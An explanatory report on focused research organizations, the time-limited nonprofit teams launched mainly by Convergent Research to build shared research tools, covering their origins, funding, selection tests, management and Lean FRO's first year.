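# Focused Research Organizations: Time-Limited Teams for Building Shared Research Tools

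## What a focused research organization is and where the idea came from

E11 Bio is a US nonprofit that is building an imaging system to make maps of the brain's wiring a hundred times cheaper. It has funding for a limited number of years and is building the system for other neuroscientists to use.

A focused research organization (FRO) is a nonprofit team funded for a fixed period to build one defined research tool, dataset or platform for others to use. The scientists Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques proposed the idea in 2020. Most existing FROs come from Convergent Research, a US nonprofit that designs, launches and oversees them. Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded it in 2021.

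### The parts of the definition

An FRO has one goal, usually to build something. *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (Marblestone and Gamick, 2025) gives the example of E11 Bio, which aims for a hundredfold cut in cost. Outsiders can check later whether it met that target. Convergent Research turns down proposals to hire twenty excellent researchers and let each follow their own ideas in a shared building, according to its advice for applicants in *Get involved*. Naming an important question is not enough either. In an interview in *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, Marblestone told the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organization, that founders should be as concrete as possible about what they will build and how people will use it.

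The people who build the tool work for the FRO full time under a chief executive, as they would in a startup. That rule comes from the memo that introduced the idea, *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine* (Rodriques and Marblestone, 2020). Rodriques and Marblestone wanted staff from both universities and industry, with pay flexible enough to attract them. Professors could advise an FRO, but its core staff could not treat it as a side project. In an ordinary joint project, a professor's need to publish papers and build a personal reputation competes with the shared work.

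Funders and founders agree at the start on when the FRO will end. Rodriques and Marblestone thought a deadline would keep the team from drifting into other work and the organization from growing old. They would have allowed a renewal only if the FRO could prove that an extension would achieve as much as the original investment. During the transition at the end, the tools, data and staff move to lasting homes.

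The last part of the definition is that the output is for others, and most writers on FROs call such output a "public good". In economics, a public good is something that many people can use at once and that is hard to stop anyone from using. An open dataset fits well because one laboratory can download it without leaving less for another, and once the file is public nobody can charge much for it. FROs use the term more loosely. Some distribute reagents, the chemical and biological materials that experiments use up, and some may license inventions to companies. Convergent Research promises that academics and nonprofits will keep free use of an FRO's inventions for research, whatever the commercial plan.

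### From a brain-mapping laboratory to a billion-dollar proposal

MIT traces the idea to conversations among researchers, most of them working on brain mapping in MIT professor Ed Boyden's laboratory. Rodriques and Marblestone published their memo in September 2020 through the Day One Project, an FAS effort to collect policy ideas for the next US administration. They asked the government to set up 16 FROs, four a year for four years, for about $1 billion in all.

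Each FRO would receive $25–75 million over five to seven years, or roughly $5–15 million a year. The proposers estimated that this was ten times a typical academic grant. The total was also close to the roughly $55 million cost of the Allen Institute's mouse brain atlas, a philanthropic project. Such "mid-scale" projects cost tens of millions of dollars, more than an ordinary academic grant but less than a megaproject such as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

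Much of the memo is about how to set up FROs quickly. At the time, the US government needed Congress's approval to create something like an FRO. The nearest recent precedent that Rodriques and Marblestone found was five quantum-information centres inside national laboratories, costing $25 million a year each, and creating them had taken an act of Congress. They proposed that Congress authorize money for the whole FRO programme at once and that the White House science office oversee it. They also suggested that a single programme manager, rather than a committee of peer reviewers, help choose the projects, so that the programme could back ideas whose feasibility experts dispute. An FRO would generally have to develop a new technology or process that made later research cheaper, faster or more reliable. Collecting a new dataset with existing methods would qualify only occasionally.

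No federal programme on that scale followed in the next few years, and philanthropists paid for most of the early work. In October 2021 Schmidt Futures (2021), a philanthropic organization founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, announced the launch of Convergent Research. Marblestone had been developing the idea as a Schmidt Futures fellow. The first two FROs were E11 Bio and Cultivarium, which makes tools for engineering microbes that biologists cannot yet easily work with. Marblestone ran Convergent for five years. In November 2026 Convergent announced on its home page, *A mission control for frontier technology*, that he would move to an advisory role on 1 December.

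In 2022, the founders, Marblestone and Gamick, took the case to a wider scientific readership in *Nature*, with four co-authors including Rodriques. *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups* presented FROs as a way to carry out mid-scale projects that universities, venture capitalists and government laboratories do not take on. A passage that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted gives their budget, about $20–100 million over around five years, and examples of milestones, which are results that the team and its funders agree on in advance and use to judge progress. A milestone might be a tenfold gain in the resolution of a measuring system or a set quantity of data.

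The stated size of an FRO has moved over the years:

| Year | Source | Budget per FRO | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Rodriques and Marblestone | $25–75 million | 5–7 years |
| 2022 | Marblestone and colleagues | $20–100 million | about 5 years |
| 2025 | Marblestone and Gamick | $20–50 million, for 10–30 full-time staff | 3–7 years |

The 2020 figures come from a request for government funding. The 2025 figures are what Convergent looked for when it launched its first FROs, largely with philanthropic money, so the lower ceiling may reflect what donors would pay as much as what the work needs. In the middle of the 2025 ranges, a team of 20 with $35 million for five years would have $350,000 per person per year to cover salaries, equipment and rent.

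Rodriques now treats these numbers as guidelines. In the interview with FAS, he said that a mission might take three years or seven, and might need three separate projects instead of one. This suggests that the definition's "one goal" is a strong default that a founder can depart from with good reason.

### How it differs from other research institutions

An FRO combines features of several older kinds of institution. It differs from them mostly in who employs the staff, what the staff are responsible for and how long the organization lasts.

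- A university laboratory rewards individual discoveries and publications, whereas an FRO hires professional scientists and engineers to build one system together.
- A multi-university centre can cost as much as an FRO (NSF, the US National Science Foundation, is putting $90 million over five years into three new research centres), but it divides the money among groups that remain in their own universities.
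- A startup has a similar team and pace, but its investors need it to sell something and to keep much of the value it creates.
- A national laboratory is a lasting government institution with large facilities and many missions, and anyone who wants to start a project there has to persuade a large bureaucracy.
- In an ARPA programme, on the model of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a manager coordinates teams at existing universities and companies, each with its own part of the problem, while an FRO brings everyone into one new organization.
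- A megaproject such as the 13-year Human Genome Project also produces shared tools and data, but at a size that society funds only once or twice in a generation, by the estimate of Wu (2023), in *Focused Research Organizations*.

Rodriques and Marblestone expected some FROs to grow out of DARPA-like programmes and others to do the engineering groundwork for a project on the scale of the Human Genome Project. For example, an FRO that made brain mapping cheap enough could pass its methods to a much larger effort to map whole brains.

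### The FROs that exist

Convergent had launched twelve FROs by late 2026. Growth was slow after the first two in 2021. Wu, citing *Forbes*, reported $50 million in philanthropic commitments in March 2023 for two more, which doubled the portfolio. By April 2026 there were ten in the United States. That month Convergent launched its first two in Britain with money from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funder, according to ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026). The American entries below follow the list in Convergent Research's *Ecosystem*.

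| FRO | Subject | What it is working on |
|---|---|---|
| E11 Bio | Brain science | Cheaper maps of the brain's wiring |
| Forest Neurotech | Brain science | Ultrasound devices that connect brains and computers |
| Meridial (UK) | Brain science | Microscopes that track connections between neurons in living animals |
| Cultivarium | Biology | Tools for engineering little-used microbes |
| Parallel Squared Technology Institute | Biology | Protein measurements on many more samples at once |
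| EvE Bio | Biology | A map of which drugs act on which targets in the body |
| Imprint | Biology | Reading the immune system's memory to find hidden causes of chronic disease |
| [C]Worthy | Climate | Open-source tools for judging carbon removal in the ocean |
| Echo Labs (UK) | Ecology | Measurements and models for forecasting the condition of ecosystems |
| Dragonfly | Astrophysics | Observing the cosmic web, the network of matter that links galaxies |
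| Lean FRO | Mathematics | Lean, a programming language and proof checker in which a computer verifies every step of a proof |
| CHI-FRO | Artificial intelligence | Standard computer models of the human mind |

Marblestone told FAS that a few of the early FROs have already turned into new nonprofits, so fewer than the twelve launched are still in their original funding period. Other groups have set up FROs without Convergent. The best-known is Bind Research in Britain, which studies proteins that have no fixed shape and are therefore hard to target with drugs. Bind brings the total to at least thirteen, and how many more there are depends on how strictly one applies the definition. Rodriques, for example, co-founded FutureHouse, a private research laboratory that he describes as "a bit different from a canonical FRO".

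Convergent Research says on its *About us* page that it has secured almost $400 million from more than 30 individuals and institutions since 2021. It matches each FRO with donors rather than paying for it from a fund of its own. Most of its listed funders are philanthropic, including the Schmidts, the Wellcome Trust and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. The list also includes two US government agencies, ARPA-E and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

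The $400 million averages about $33 million for each of the twelve FROs, in the middle of the range that Marblestone and Gamick give. Funding varies widely, however. Echo Labs started with £7 million from ARIA, well under the usual minimum, and Meridial with £14 million. The total is about two fifths of the money that Rodriques and Marblestone requested in their 2020 memo, and the number of FROs is three quarters of what they proposed. Governments have since shown more interest, and NSF now invites proposals from teams under an initiative called X-Labs.

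The memo's examples ranged from brain mapping and climate technology to antibiotics, but did not include AI. Convergent has since begun looking for projects in AI as well. Marblestone and Gamick list the control of AI systems among the urgent problems for which they are considering FROs, and their open call with ARIA invited proposals on mathematics for safe AI.

Two fields of AI research come up most often in such proposals. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model and how that produces its behaviour. A modern model consists of billions of numbers set by an automatic training process, so even its engineers cannot tell why it gave a particular answer just by inspecting those numbers. To find out, researchers need software that records and alters a model's internal activity, and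 many of them could share the same software.

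## How a problem is chosen: tools that universities and startups leave unbuilt

The case for FROs is an argument about incentives. Rodriques and Marblestone gave the core of it in their 2020 memo, and it runs in four steps:

1. Academic careers reward individual credit and published papers.
2. Investors back a company only if it can charge for enough of what it creates.
3. Some research tools need a coordinated team of engineers for several years, and yield few papers and little revenue.
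4. Universities and companies therefore leave these tools unbuilt unless a funder sets up a team for the purpose.

### What universities and investors reward

In a 2023 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *Science is learning from start-ups*, Marblestone said that an academic laboratory tends to divide its work to suit people's careers, because each graduate student needs a separate thesis and each postdoctoral researcher wants to be first author of a paper on a subject that no colleague has taken. An industrial team works backwards from the product to decide which engineers to hire.

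Professors face the same pressure. Gamick told the National Academies that professors have to win grants in their own name and often choose projects that will help their students do the same. She quoted Eric Betzig, a Nobel laureate who wants to build a demanding imaging system for living tissue. Betzig's complaints about academia include high staff turnover, tight resources and the difficulty of working on only one thing.

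E11 Bio's brain-mapping system is an example of a project that is hard to do at a university. Its labels, chemistry, microscopes and software all have to work together, and Marblestone said that the job did not split well into separate papers or theses.

A startup can hire that kind of team, but it needs revenue. Cultivarium develops methods for growing little-used microbes and getting DNA into them, which Marblestone compares to recipes. Once Cultivarium publishes a recipe, any biologist can follow it without paying. Investors would have reason to prefer a company that kept its recipes private or worked on a single microbe with a valuable product.

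These incentives also affect which ideas anyone hears about. Researchers cannot spend time writing proposals for projects they doubt will be funded, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Why Progress Depends on Funding*. A funder who waits for applications may therefore not learn that a tool is missing.

### A small model of the gap

Suppose that a tool costs C to build and is worth V in total to everyone who would use it. A company selling the tool can capture only a share s of that worth, so its revenue is sV. The tool is worth building if V is greater than C. A company can afford to build it only if sV is greater than C. FROs are for the tools in between:

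sV < C < V

All the numbers in the table below are invented. The tool costs $40 million in every row.

| Case | Worth to users (V) | Share captured (s) | Revenue (sV) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, with some paid support | $200 million | 10% | $20 million | Worth building, but investors would lose money |
| Drug companies begin to buy licences | $200 million | 30% | $60 million | A startup can build it |
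| For subscribers only, so fewer people use it | $100 million | 50% | $50 million | A startup can build it, but it does less good |
| Free, but few people want it | $30 million | 10% | $3 million | Not worth building |

The project becomes a possible startup when s exceeds C/V, which is 20% in the top two rows. A new group of paying customers is enough to cause this, even if the tool stays the same. A project could therefore suit an FRO one year and investors a few years later.

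The subscription case is harder to judge because a company could make money from it, even though the total gain after costs would be $60 million, compared with $160 million for the free version. Convergent Research advises applicants to form a startup if they can do so "without severely curtailing or altering" the project's mission. A founder who would have to lock out half the users could reasonably argue that a startup would severely curtail it.

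Risk widens the gap between what is worth building and what investors will fund. If the licensed tool in the second row has a 50% chance of working, its expected worth falls to $100 million and its expected revenue to $30 million. It is still worth building, but investors would now expect a loss.

The model explains only why startups leave a tool unbuilt. A professor with a government grant does not need revenue, so a low s does not stop a university from building the tool. To explain why universities leave it unbuilt too, proponents have to show that grants and academic careers cannot support the right kind of team.

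### How Convergent looks for missing tools

The search began in 2020, when Marblestone interviewed scientists in dozens of fields outside neuroscience and, as MIT reports, found that they had the same funding gap. Convergent still asks scientists what tool would unblock their whole field, and it also invites proposals. An open call with ARIA drew nearly 100 applications, and five of the teams entered a residency. Marblestone and Gamick found that scientists rarely sketch such projects until someone makes a credible offer, because they are busy with experiments and papers.

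Interviews and calls feed into roadmapping, the process of surveying a field to find the missing capabilities that hold back many researchers. In *A Beginner's Guide to Scientific Roadmapping*, Marblestone (2025) recommends subjects where experts agree that success would transform the field but disagree about whether it is feasible soon. The goal also has to be precise. "Work on Alzheimer's" would pull a group in too many directions, whereas mapping all the wiring of a mouse brain for a large but reasonable sum gives people something to calculate.

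The organizer then brings together experts who are frustrated with the limits of their field and newcomers who do not share its assumptions. They identify the constraints on each route to the goal and ask whether anyone could work around them. The roadmap may include routes that some of its contributors do not believe in. Convergent estimates that a workshop and a white paper cost about $60,000, a small fraction of the cost of an FRO.

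In 2023 Convergent held such a workshop on far-UVC, a band of ultraviolet light that could reduce the airborne spread of disease in a pandemic. Existing lamps cost too much, so specialists in solid-state light sources mapped out ways to make cheaper ones, according to Convergent Research's *In the News*. Other roadmaps come from outside Convergent, such as a 2018 paper by Harrison Specht and Nikolai Slavov on how to measure proteins in many more single cells with far greater sensitivity. Marblestone credits that paper with leading to the Parallel Squared Technology Institute, now an FRO.

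Marblestone finds roadmapping useful in fields where physics sets known limits, such as recording from neurons. But he says a roadmap to human-level play at the board game Go would have been hard to draw in advance, because nobody knew what a solution would need.

#### The tech tree

Convergent compares missing tools using a "tech tree", a chart from strategy games that shows which simple technologies a player must acquire before more advanced ones. Finished products are at the tips of the branches, and the capabilities that many of them depend on form the trunk. Convergent prefers to fill gaps near the trunk. For example, it chose Lean because so much of science relies on mathematics.

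Trunk technologies are easier to identify in hindsight. Marblestone and Gamick's leading example is DNA sequencing. The cost of sequencing a million letters of DNA fell from over $5,000 to less than a penny in two decades, and they write that earlier developers failed to foresee many of the uses that followed. This suggests that forecasters can badly underrate a basic tool, and it means that nobody can rank today's candidates with much confidence.

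#### The Gap Map

Convergent Research published some of its findings in April 2025 as a free online database, the *Fundamental Development Gap Map v1.0*. The top layer of the three-layer map lists gaps, which are obstacles that hold back research. Each gap links to one or more "foundational capabilities", meaning tools, technologies or datasets that could remove it. Each capability links to papers, roadmaps, prototypes, funding programmes and organizations already working on it.

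Convergent Research lists *Limited Understanding of the Chemical Reaction Space* as one gap and links it to three capabilities, including an open dataset that would combine several kinds of measurement of the same chemicals. These measurements are now in separate databases or behind paywalls.

The map covers 20 fields and draws on hundreds of conversations with scientists, technologists and people who build organizations. Convergent Research warns that the map is not comprehensive or ranked, and invites readers to add to it. The links to existing work help readers check the incentive argument by showing whether someone is already building the tool.

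The map lists well over 200 capabilities. Some closely match existing FROs, such as recipes for new microbes (Cultivarium) and a map of which drugs act on which targets (EvE Bio). Several others concern AI safety, including tools that use AI to explain the behaviour of other AI systems. Many entries would not suit an FRO, and readers have to work out for themselves which ones would. One entry is a proposal to tax revenue from AI, and another is a mission to look for life on the moons Europa or Enceladus. The entry on low-energy nuclear reactions (cold fusion) includes a note that practical results are unlikely.

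### The tests for a proposal

A proposal that reaches Convergent goes through these steps:

1. Staff read a version of a few pages, consult specialists and question the proposers.
2. Convergent looks for a possible funder in its network. It helps the team develop the idea only if a funder shows enough interest.
3. The founders write a long technical proposal with milestones and a plan for passing the technology on.
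4. Convergent and outside experts review and revise the proposal. Much of the review is about exactly how researchers would use the result.

Convergent also consults experts on dangers to society, and has turned down three or four potential FROs for that reason.

Funders get involved before the detailed technical review, so existing FROs work on problems that passed Convergent's tests and also appealed to a donor. A problem in a field that few donors care about could pass every test and still not get an FRO.

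The tests themselves come mostly from the common mistakes that Convergent lists for applicants, and from Marblestone's advice in his interview with FAS:

- **Could an existing institution do it with more money?** If so, it should. Projects that need many engineers at industry wages, or a lot of work that nobody can publish, are more likely to need an FRO.
- **Could a startup do it with its mission intact?** Far more venture capital than philanthropic money is available for science, so Convergent sends such projects to investors.
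- **Is it one project?** A general research area is too broad, and so is a collection of individual projects under one roof.
- **Is it a tool, or the field's biggest prize?** Applicants often want to attack the most famous problem directly. Convergent thinks that unglamorous tools often do more for a field.
- **Who would use it, and for what?** Marblestone wants founders to explain how the tool would spread through the field and what it would make possible.

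Cultivarium easily passes most of these tests. A university biologist usually has a grant to study something about an organism, and spending years learning how to grow it would leave little time for that study. Cultivarium can build robots that test many growing conditions at once. It has one goal, and it serves research on many microbes instead of developing one valuable product.

Whether a startup could do this work is a closer call. Marblestone told Clearer Thinking that parts of it could succeed commercially, and pointed to Ginkgo Bioworks, a large company that engineers microbes as a service. Ginkgo works mostly with the small set of organisms that biologists already know how to handle. His case for an FRO depends on giving the recipes to everyone, which would be hard to do while earning a return for investors.

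A fusion reactor is a poor fit for a focused research organization. Building one takes a large engineering team and has a clear goal, but venture capitalists have already put billions of dollars into companies that are trying to do it, and a reactor is the biggest commercial prize in the field. A neutron source for testing reactor wall materials fits better. Fusion reactions release neutrons that damage the walls, and researchers need similar neutrons to test wall materials. Many fusion companies would benefit from such a source, but Marblestone doubts that building one would give investors the returns they want.

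### Do universities and companies really leave these tools unbuilt?

Universities already have engineering groups and large research centres, but Renaissance Philanthropy's *Mid-Scale Science*, a guide for donors, argues that the money in these centres is spread too thinly. A typical government-funded centre has 20 or more lead researchers at several universities, and each researcher gets enough money for about one student or postdoctoral researcher. University pay also makes it hard to hire and keep chip designers or machine-learning engineers. *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, a proposal for federally funded independent laboratories, describes the centres funded by NSF, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy as loosely connected.

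Both documents argue for new ways of funding science, so their authors have a reason to stress the faults of the old ones. Both faults are also avoidable. A government could give a whole centre grant to one team, and a university could pay its engineers more. Marblestone and Gamick claim less. They call research centres indispensable, credit them with many crucial tools, and object mainly that the centres are slow to assemble a new engineering team when someone notices a gap. This claim is easier to defend, but it makes an FRO less essential. If a university centre would have built the same tool two years later, the FRO has added two years of use. For the hypothetical $200 million tool, with its value spread evenly over ten years, those two years are worth $40 million, the same as the tool's cost.

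Companies build research tools too. Industry helped make DNA sequencing cheap, alongside academic laboratories and the Human Genome Project. Wagen (2023), in *For-Profit Micro Focused Research Organizations*, made the commercial case as a joke. He proposed a new kind of scientific organization that would raise about $10 million from investors, hire experienced staff and have to become profitable, then revealed that he had described a startup. He argued that most research is less basic than scientists like to think, so startups could profitably do much of what academic laboratories do now. In the model's terms, he thinks s is often higher than academics assume.

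Proponents of FROs accept part of this, and Wagen accepts that some basic research is a public good and wants startups to work alongside FROs. They disagree about how many tools startups can build and how many need an FRO. Renaissance Philanthropy says that venture capitalists have usually preferred companies that use a new platform to develop drugs over companies that build the platform and make it widely available. That preference would keep s low for shared tools even in a rich industry like pharmaceuticals.

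Marblestone adds that nobody may know what a tool is good for until scientists have tried it. An FRO might eventually lead to billion-dollar companies, but a team that tried to guarantee this would have to narrow its work too early. This is plausible for a tool like Cultivarium's, which could have uses in many industries. The claim is hard to test, though, because even if an FRO's technology later leads to a successful company, critics and supporters can still disagree about whether investors would have funded it from the beginning.

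The most damaging possibility is that a tool is missing because few people want it. The first and last rows of the table look the same from the outside, since in both cases nobody has built the tool. Most biologists work with a few familiar microbes such as *E. coli*. Marblestone says this is because they lack recipes for the others, but *E. coli* may also be good enough for most of what they do.

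Convergent's main protection is the review of how researchers would use the result. Marblestone and Gamick also say that a tool needs an active group of users, not just proof that it works. These are sensible precautions, but much of the evidence at this stage is what scientists say they would do, and they can praise a free tool without committing to use it. It would be better evidence if laboratories set aside staff time to try a prototype, or had already built crude versions for themselves. Some of this evidence could come from the small "seedling" projects that Gamick described to the National Academies, in which a few people test an FRO's basic assumptions before the full team starts.

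### Are there really 100 to 200 such problems?

Marblestone and Gamick estimate that science currently has "perhaps 100 to 200" missing capabilities that would suit an FRO, which they say is many more projects than Convergent can support. They base the number on their early roadmapping and do not give a calculation. At $20–50 million each, building them all would cost $2–10 billion.

The number of gaps depends heavily on what counts as one. The chemistry entry in the Gap Map could count as one problem or three. The International Energy Agency's *Innovation Gaps*, which defines a gap differently, lists around 100 in clean energy technology alone, though many of these may suit companies or government laboratories.

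The interviews could also make the estimate too high, because scientists who hope for funding have a reason to call their favourite tool a bottleneck. They could make it too low as well, since other scientists have never worked out ideas that they saw no way to pay for.

To check the estimate, Convergent could first publish the list behind it, with a sentence on why neither a university nor a company would build each tool. Two groups of outside experts could then apply the tests separately. If they often disagreed about which entries passed, the total would mean little.

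Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they have missed, and it could also estimate how many research gaps a survey has missed. Suppose two teams survey science independently, and one finds 60 suitable gaps and the other 50, with 20 on both lists (these numbers are also invented). The first team has found 20 of the second team's 50, or 40%. If it has also found about 40% of all the gaps, the total is about 150. If the lists shared only 5 gaps, the estimate would be 600. The teams would have to interview different people, since two teams that consulted the same well-known scientists would produce similar lists and underestimate the total.

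Such a count would not show that the tools need special funding. To find out, someone could check in 2030 which of the 2025 Gap Map entries that pass the tests had been built. If universities and companies had built many of them without an FRO, the estimate was too high. If a tool was missing, the next step would be to ask whether researchers still wanted it.

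## How an FRO is funded, staffed and managed

Meridial and Echo Labs, the two British FROs, took about 15 months to get from an open call to a launch. Convergent Research's *Call for Focused Research Organizations (FROs) in the UK* gave this timetable:

1. In early 2025, founders could send in a short concept paper for feedback. They then wrote a five-page proposal that explained why the project needed an FRO.
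2. In April, a panel of experts interviewed selected teams for about an hour on the technical plan and their ability to lead.
3. On 15 May, the finalists came to Britain to pitch their projects and take part in workshops.
4. From June to December, the winning teams turned their ideas into full technical and operational plans during a residency. They also interviewed researchers who might use the tool.
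5. In early 2026, they pitched to a panel of funders.

Convergent Research (2026) announced the two launches with ARIA on 21 April. The residency took 20 hours a week and offered each participant £20,000. Founders could keep their existing jobs during it, but had to agree to run the FRO full time if it won funding. If each of the five teams had two members, the payments came to £200,000, about 1% of the £21 million that ARIA then gave the two winners.

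Convergent's first American founders had no such course. Marblestone told Clearer Thinking that the E11 Bio team spent "the better part of a year" on its plan and kept working on it after the launch. The team had to work out how many proteins it would need to label neurons, how to get the neurons to make those proteins, and which microscopes and chemistry would detect them.

A founding team needs managers as well as scientists. In his interview with FAS, Marblestone advised founders not to settle too early on who will do which job, because roles change as the team learns to work together. Outside experts review each plan, but he does not want a committee to design the project, because a committee could remove the unusual ideas that make it worth trying.

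### Lean FRO's first year

Lean FRO publishes its plans and results, so outsiders can follow its progress since launch. The computer scientist Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. Ten years later it was popular with some mathematicians but still hard to use on large projects. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation had already learned that academic careers give people little reason to make this kind of improvement. It granted $1,967,868 for a team that would include product, project and community managers as well as mathematicians and software engineers, according to its *Convergent Research* (2023).

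Sloan's grant was less than a tenth of $20 million, the low end of Convergent's usual range, so Lean needed more donors. Lean FRO's *Mission*, which announced the launch on 25 July 2023, named two others, Simons Foundation International and Richard Merkin. Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs donate, joined them during the first year. Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, later gave another $5 million, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*.

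Lean FRO legally operates under Convergent. Convergent Research's *About FROs* describes Convergent as the parent nonprofit and the FROs as its subsidiaries. A new team can therefore use Convergent's lawyers, accounts and personnel staff, and donors can give through an existing charity. Convergent's tax filings, reproduced in ProPublica's *Convergent Research Inc*, list the heads of several FROs among its key employees. Other arrangements are possible, and the British call, for example, allowed independent nonprofits and private companies.

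The chief executive of an FRO also has less power than many startup founders. A founder who owns most of a company's shares can outvote its investors, but a nonprofit has no shares. The chief executive answers to a board and reports to the funders.

Lean FRO's first plan, which covered August 2023 to July 2024, put named engineers in charge of particular parts of the software, such as the standard library and the plug-in that connects Lean to a popular code editor. In its review of the year, Lean FRO reported that it had hired eleven people and set up a board of directors and an advisory board.

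### Staff and pay

Convergent's founders worried at first that nobody would join an organization that offered neither a university's tenure nor a startup's shares. But Marblestone told MIT that recruitment had gone well. FROs have attracted former heads of academic departments and people who helped found large corporate laboratories. Convergent expects staff to find good jobs afterwards because they will be experts in a new technology.

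According to the tax filings, Convergent's highest-paid employee in 2024 was William Biederman, the chief technology officer of Forest Neurotech, who received about $472,000. Marblestone received $431,000, and the chief executives of Cultivarium and EvE Bio each earned about $340,000. Salaries for staff below the top executives made up almost half of Convergent's spending that year.

Marblestone and Gamick say that FROs pay competitively but must work hard to recruit some senior people from large technology companies. They conclude that attracting talent "is not an obstacle", but their evidence covers the people who joined better than those who declined offers. The problem probably varies by field, because a protein chemist has fewer very high-paying offers to give up than a chip designer or a machine-learning engineer.

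### From fixed milestones to adaptable ones

Many early FRO proposals modeled their milestones on those of DARPA, which writes specific numerical goals into its contracts years in advance. The Parallel Squared Technology Institute (PTI) launched in March 2023 with targets of this kind. Its founder, Nikolai Slavov, expected to increase the scale of protein analysis tenfold in two years and up to a thousandfold in five, according to Northeastern University's *‘Game-changing’ Alzheimer’s research by Northeastern professor is major beneficiary*. In the same week, Schmidt Futures (2023) described PTI's aim as measuring proteins in single cells at a hundredth of the cost, a separate target that a team could miss even if it reached Slavov's.

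Marblestone and Gamick found that such goals were hard to set well. Nobody could predict the right intermediate steps several years ahead, and teams learned most from experiments that failed. The usual startup measures did not help much either, because rising revenue or a new round of investment is weak evidence that a research tool works. They now advise FROs to set goals at several levels.

The table applies their advice to a brain-mapping project. The overall aim is E11 Bio's, and the other entries are invented.

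| Level | Example | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Overall aim, or "North Star" | Map the brain's wiring at a hundredth of today's cost | Almost never |
| Go/no-go point | After two years, trace the neurons in a test block of mouse brain with 95% accuracy, at a tenth of today's cost | Only if the board and funders agree |
| Intermediate goal | After one year, have 20 protein labels that work together in the same tissue | When results point to a better route |
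| Near-term plan | Hire a microscope engineer and repeat the last three staining runs | Several times a year |

The labels give each neuron a molecular "colour" so that software can distinguish it from its neighbours. If each label is either present or absent, 20 labels give 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. If the team has only 12 working labels after a year, there are 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. Assuming all combinations are equally common and a neuron has 200 close neighbours, the chance that at least one neighbour shares its colour is about 5% with 12 labels and about 0.02% with 20.

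Under a fixed contract, the team has missed its milestone and might spend another six months on the last eight labels. The newer system means it could decide that software can separate most of the matching neurons by their shape, and move its chemists to a more urgent problem. The two-year test stays the same, so if the team was wrong about the software, the test will show that its accuracy is below 95%.

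Go/no-go points are the strictest part of the system, because a project that fails one may have to close. Eric Schmidt said in Forbes' *Why Billionaires Ken Griffin and Eric Schmidt Are Spending $50 Million* that every Convergent FRO had one at two years. As a major donor, he also interviewed founding teams and helped set their goals and milestones.

#### How Lean FRO changed its goals

Lean FRO chose five measures for its first year. Three counted use, and all rose: monthly active users by 49%, university and other courses by 89%, and packages (software that others can reuse) by 372%. The other two were about the tool itself, and both caused trouble.

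One measure was the time Lean takes to check a million lines of code. The team found this harder to improve than expected and decided to break the measure into parts. The other was the "overhead factor", which is the length of a proof in Lean divided by its length in ordinary mathematical writing. In its first plan, Lean FRO estimated that this factor was often more than 20, so one page of mathematics could take over 20 pages of Lean. A year later, the team concluded that it could not calculate the figure reliably and began looking for a replacement.

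Dropping a bad measure was sensible, but it left the first-year review with no figure for whether proofs had become easier to write, which was one of the project's main aims. The rise in users is only indirect evidence, since AI companies' new interest in Lean could also have drawn people to it.

In its roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027, Lean FRO switched from yearly to six-month plans because its field was changing too fast to plan a year ahead. It also decided not to build better tools for finding errors in Lean programs, although users often ask for them, because AI agents are already good at this work. A plan fixed in 2023 could easily have committed engineers to building these tools.

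### Can a team with adaptable goals be held to account?

A team that can rewrite its goals can always appear to be meeting them. In the brain-mapping example, the chemists might say that 12 labels are enough only because they have failed to make more. A donor who is not a neuroscientist would find it hard to tell whether 12 really are enough.

Convergent puts its own people between the team and the donors. It has seats on the FROs' boards, reports to funders and manages milestones centrally. It can hold a team to its most important milestones, support a change of plan it finds convincing, and help reorganize the leadership. Convergent calls this role "mission control". It also uses outside reviewers to check progress.

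This arrangement should work well to keep a team from drifting, because Convergent's staff know the project in detail and have seen other FROs face similar choices. It is less effective at correcting optimism that Convergent shares, because Convergent helped choose the project and raise the money, and its reputation with donors depends on its FROs doing well. Convergent also both enforces the milestones and helps teams argue for changing them, and these two jobs can conflict.

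In their account of the first four years, Marblestone and Gamick do not mention any FRO that closed at a go/no-go point. Every project may have deserved to continue, but they describe FROs as high-risk, so some should fail over a longer period if the go/no-go decisions are made honestly.

Convergent Research says that donors who give $1 million or more to an FRO that already has a main donor can make their gift conditional on adequate progress. A donor could also ask for the go/no-go test in writing at the start, a dated record of every change to the goals, and a verdict from reviewers whom Convergent did not choose. The team could still change its plan every quarter under these terms.

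### What proved difficult

Convergent has been fairly open about its problems, many of which involve management. Some founders took too long over important decisions or did not want to release a tool until it felt perfect. Others struggled to manage a fast-growing team. Graduate schools rarely teach scientists to run large projects, so Convergent now recommends that every leader have an executive coach. It also wants FROs to hire operational and technical managers from industry early on.

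Lean FRO had some of these growing pains. In its first-year review, the team acknowledged that it had been slow to respond to new users' problems, had not finished the reference manual and needed a better system for deciding which bugs to fix first. It had also underestimated the work needed on Mathlib, the large library of mathematics that volunteers write in Lean.

Some FROs have had to change their strategy or their executives partway through. Marblestone and Gamick do not name these FROs, but they describe such changes as difficult and say that part of Convergent's job is to guide teams through them. A project is harder to manage when it involves several kinds of work, such as software and laboratory hardware. It is also harder to manage when it has several donors with different priorities, because the team has to explain a change of plan to each one.

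Rodriques has also seen some founders assume that once they have several years of money, they can focus on research without publishing or talking to funders. He told FAS that he strongly disagrees. Publishing and fundraising both bring feedback, and the sooner a team gets it, the sooner it can correct its mistakes. He wants FROs to publish "early and often" and to keep talking to funders even when they do not need money.

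One attraction of working at an FRO is that scientists can stop chasing papers and grants, and his advice does not change that. An FRO's engineers do not each need to be first author of something, so the team can publish whatever helps users or invites useful criticism. Marblestone says that journals are usually too slow for this, and that FROs mostly post preprints, which are papers put online before journal review.

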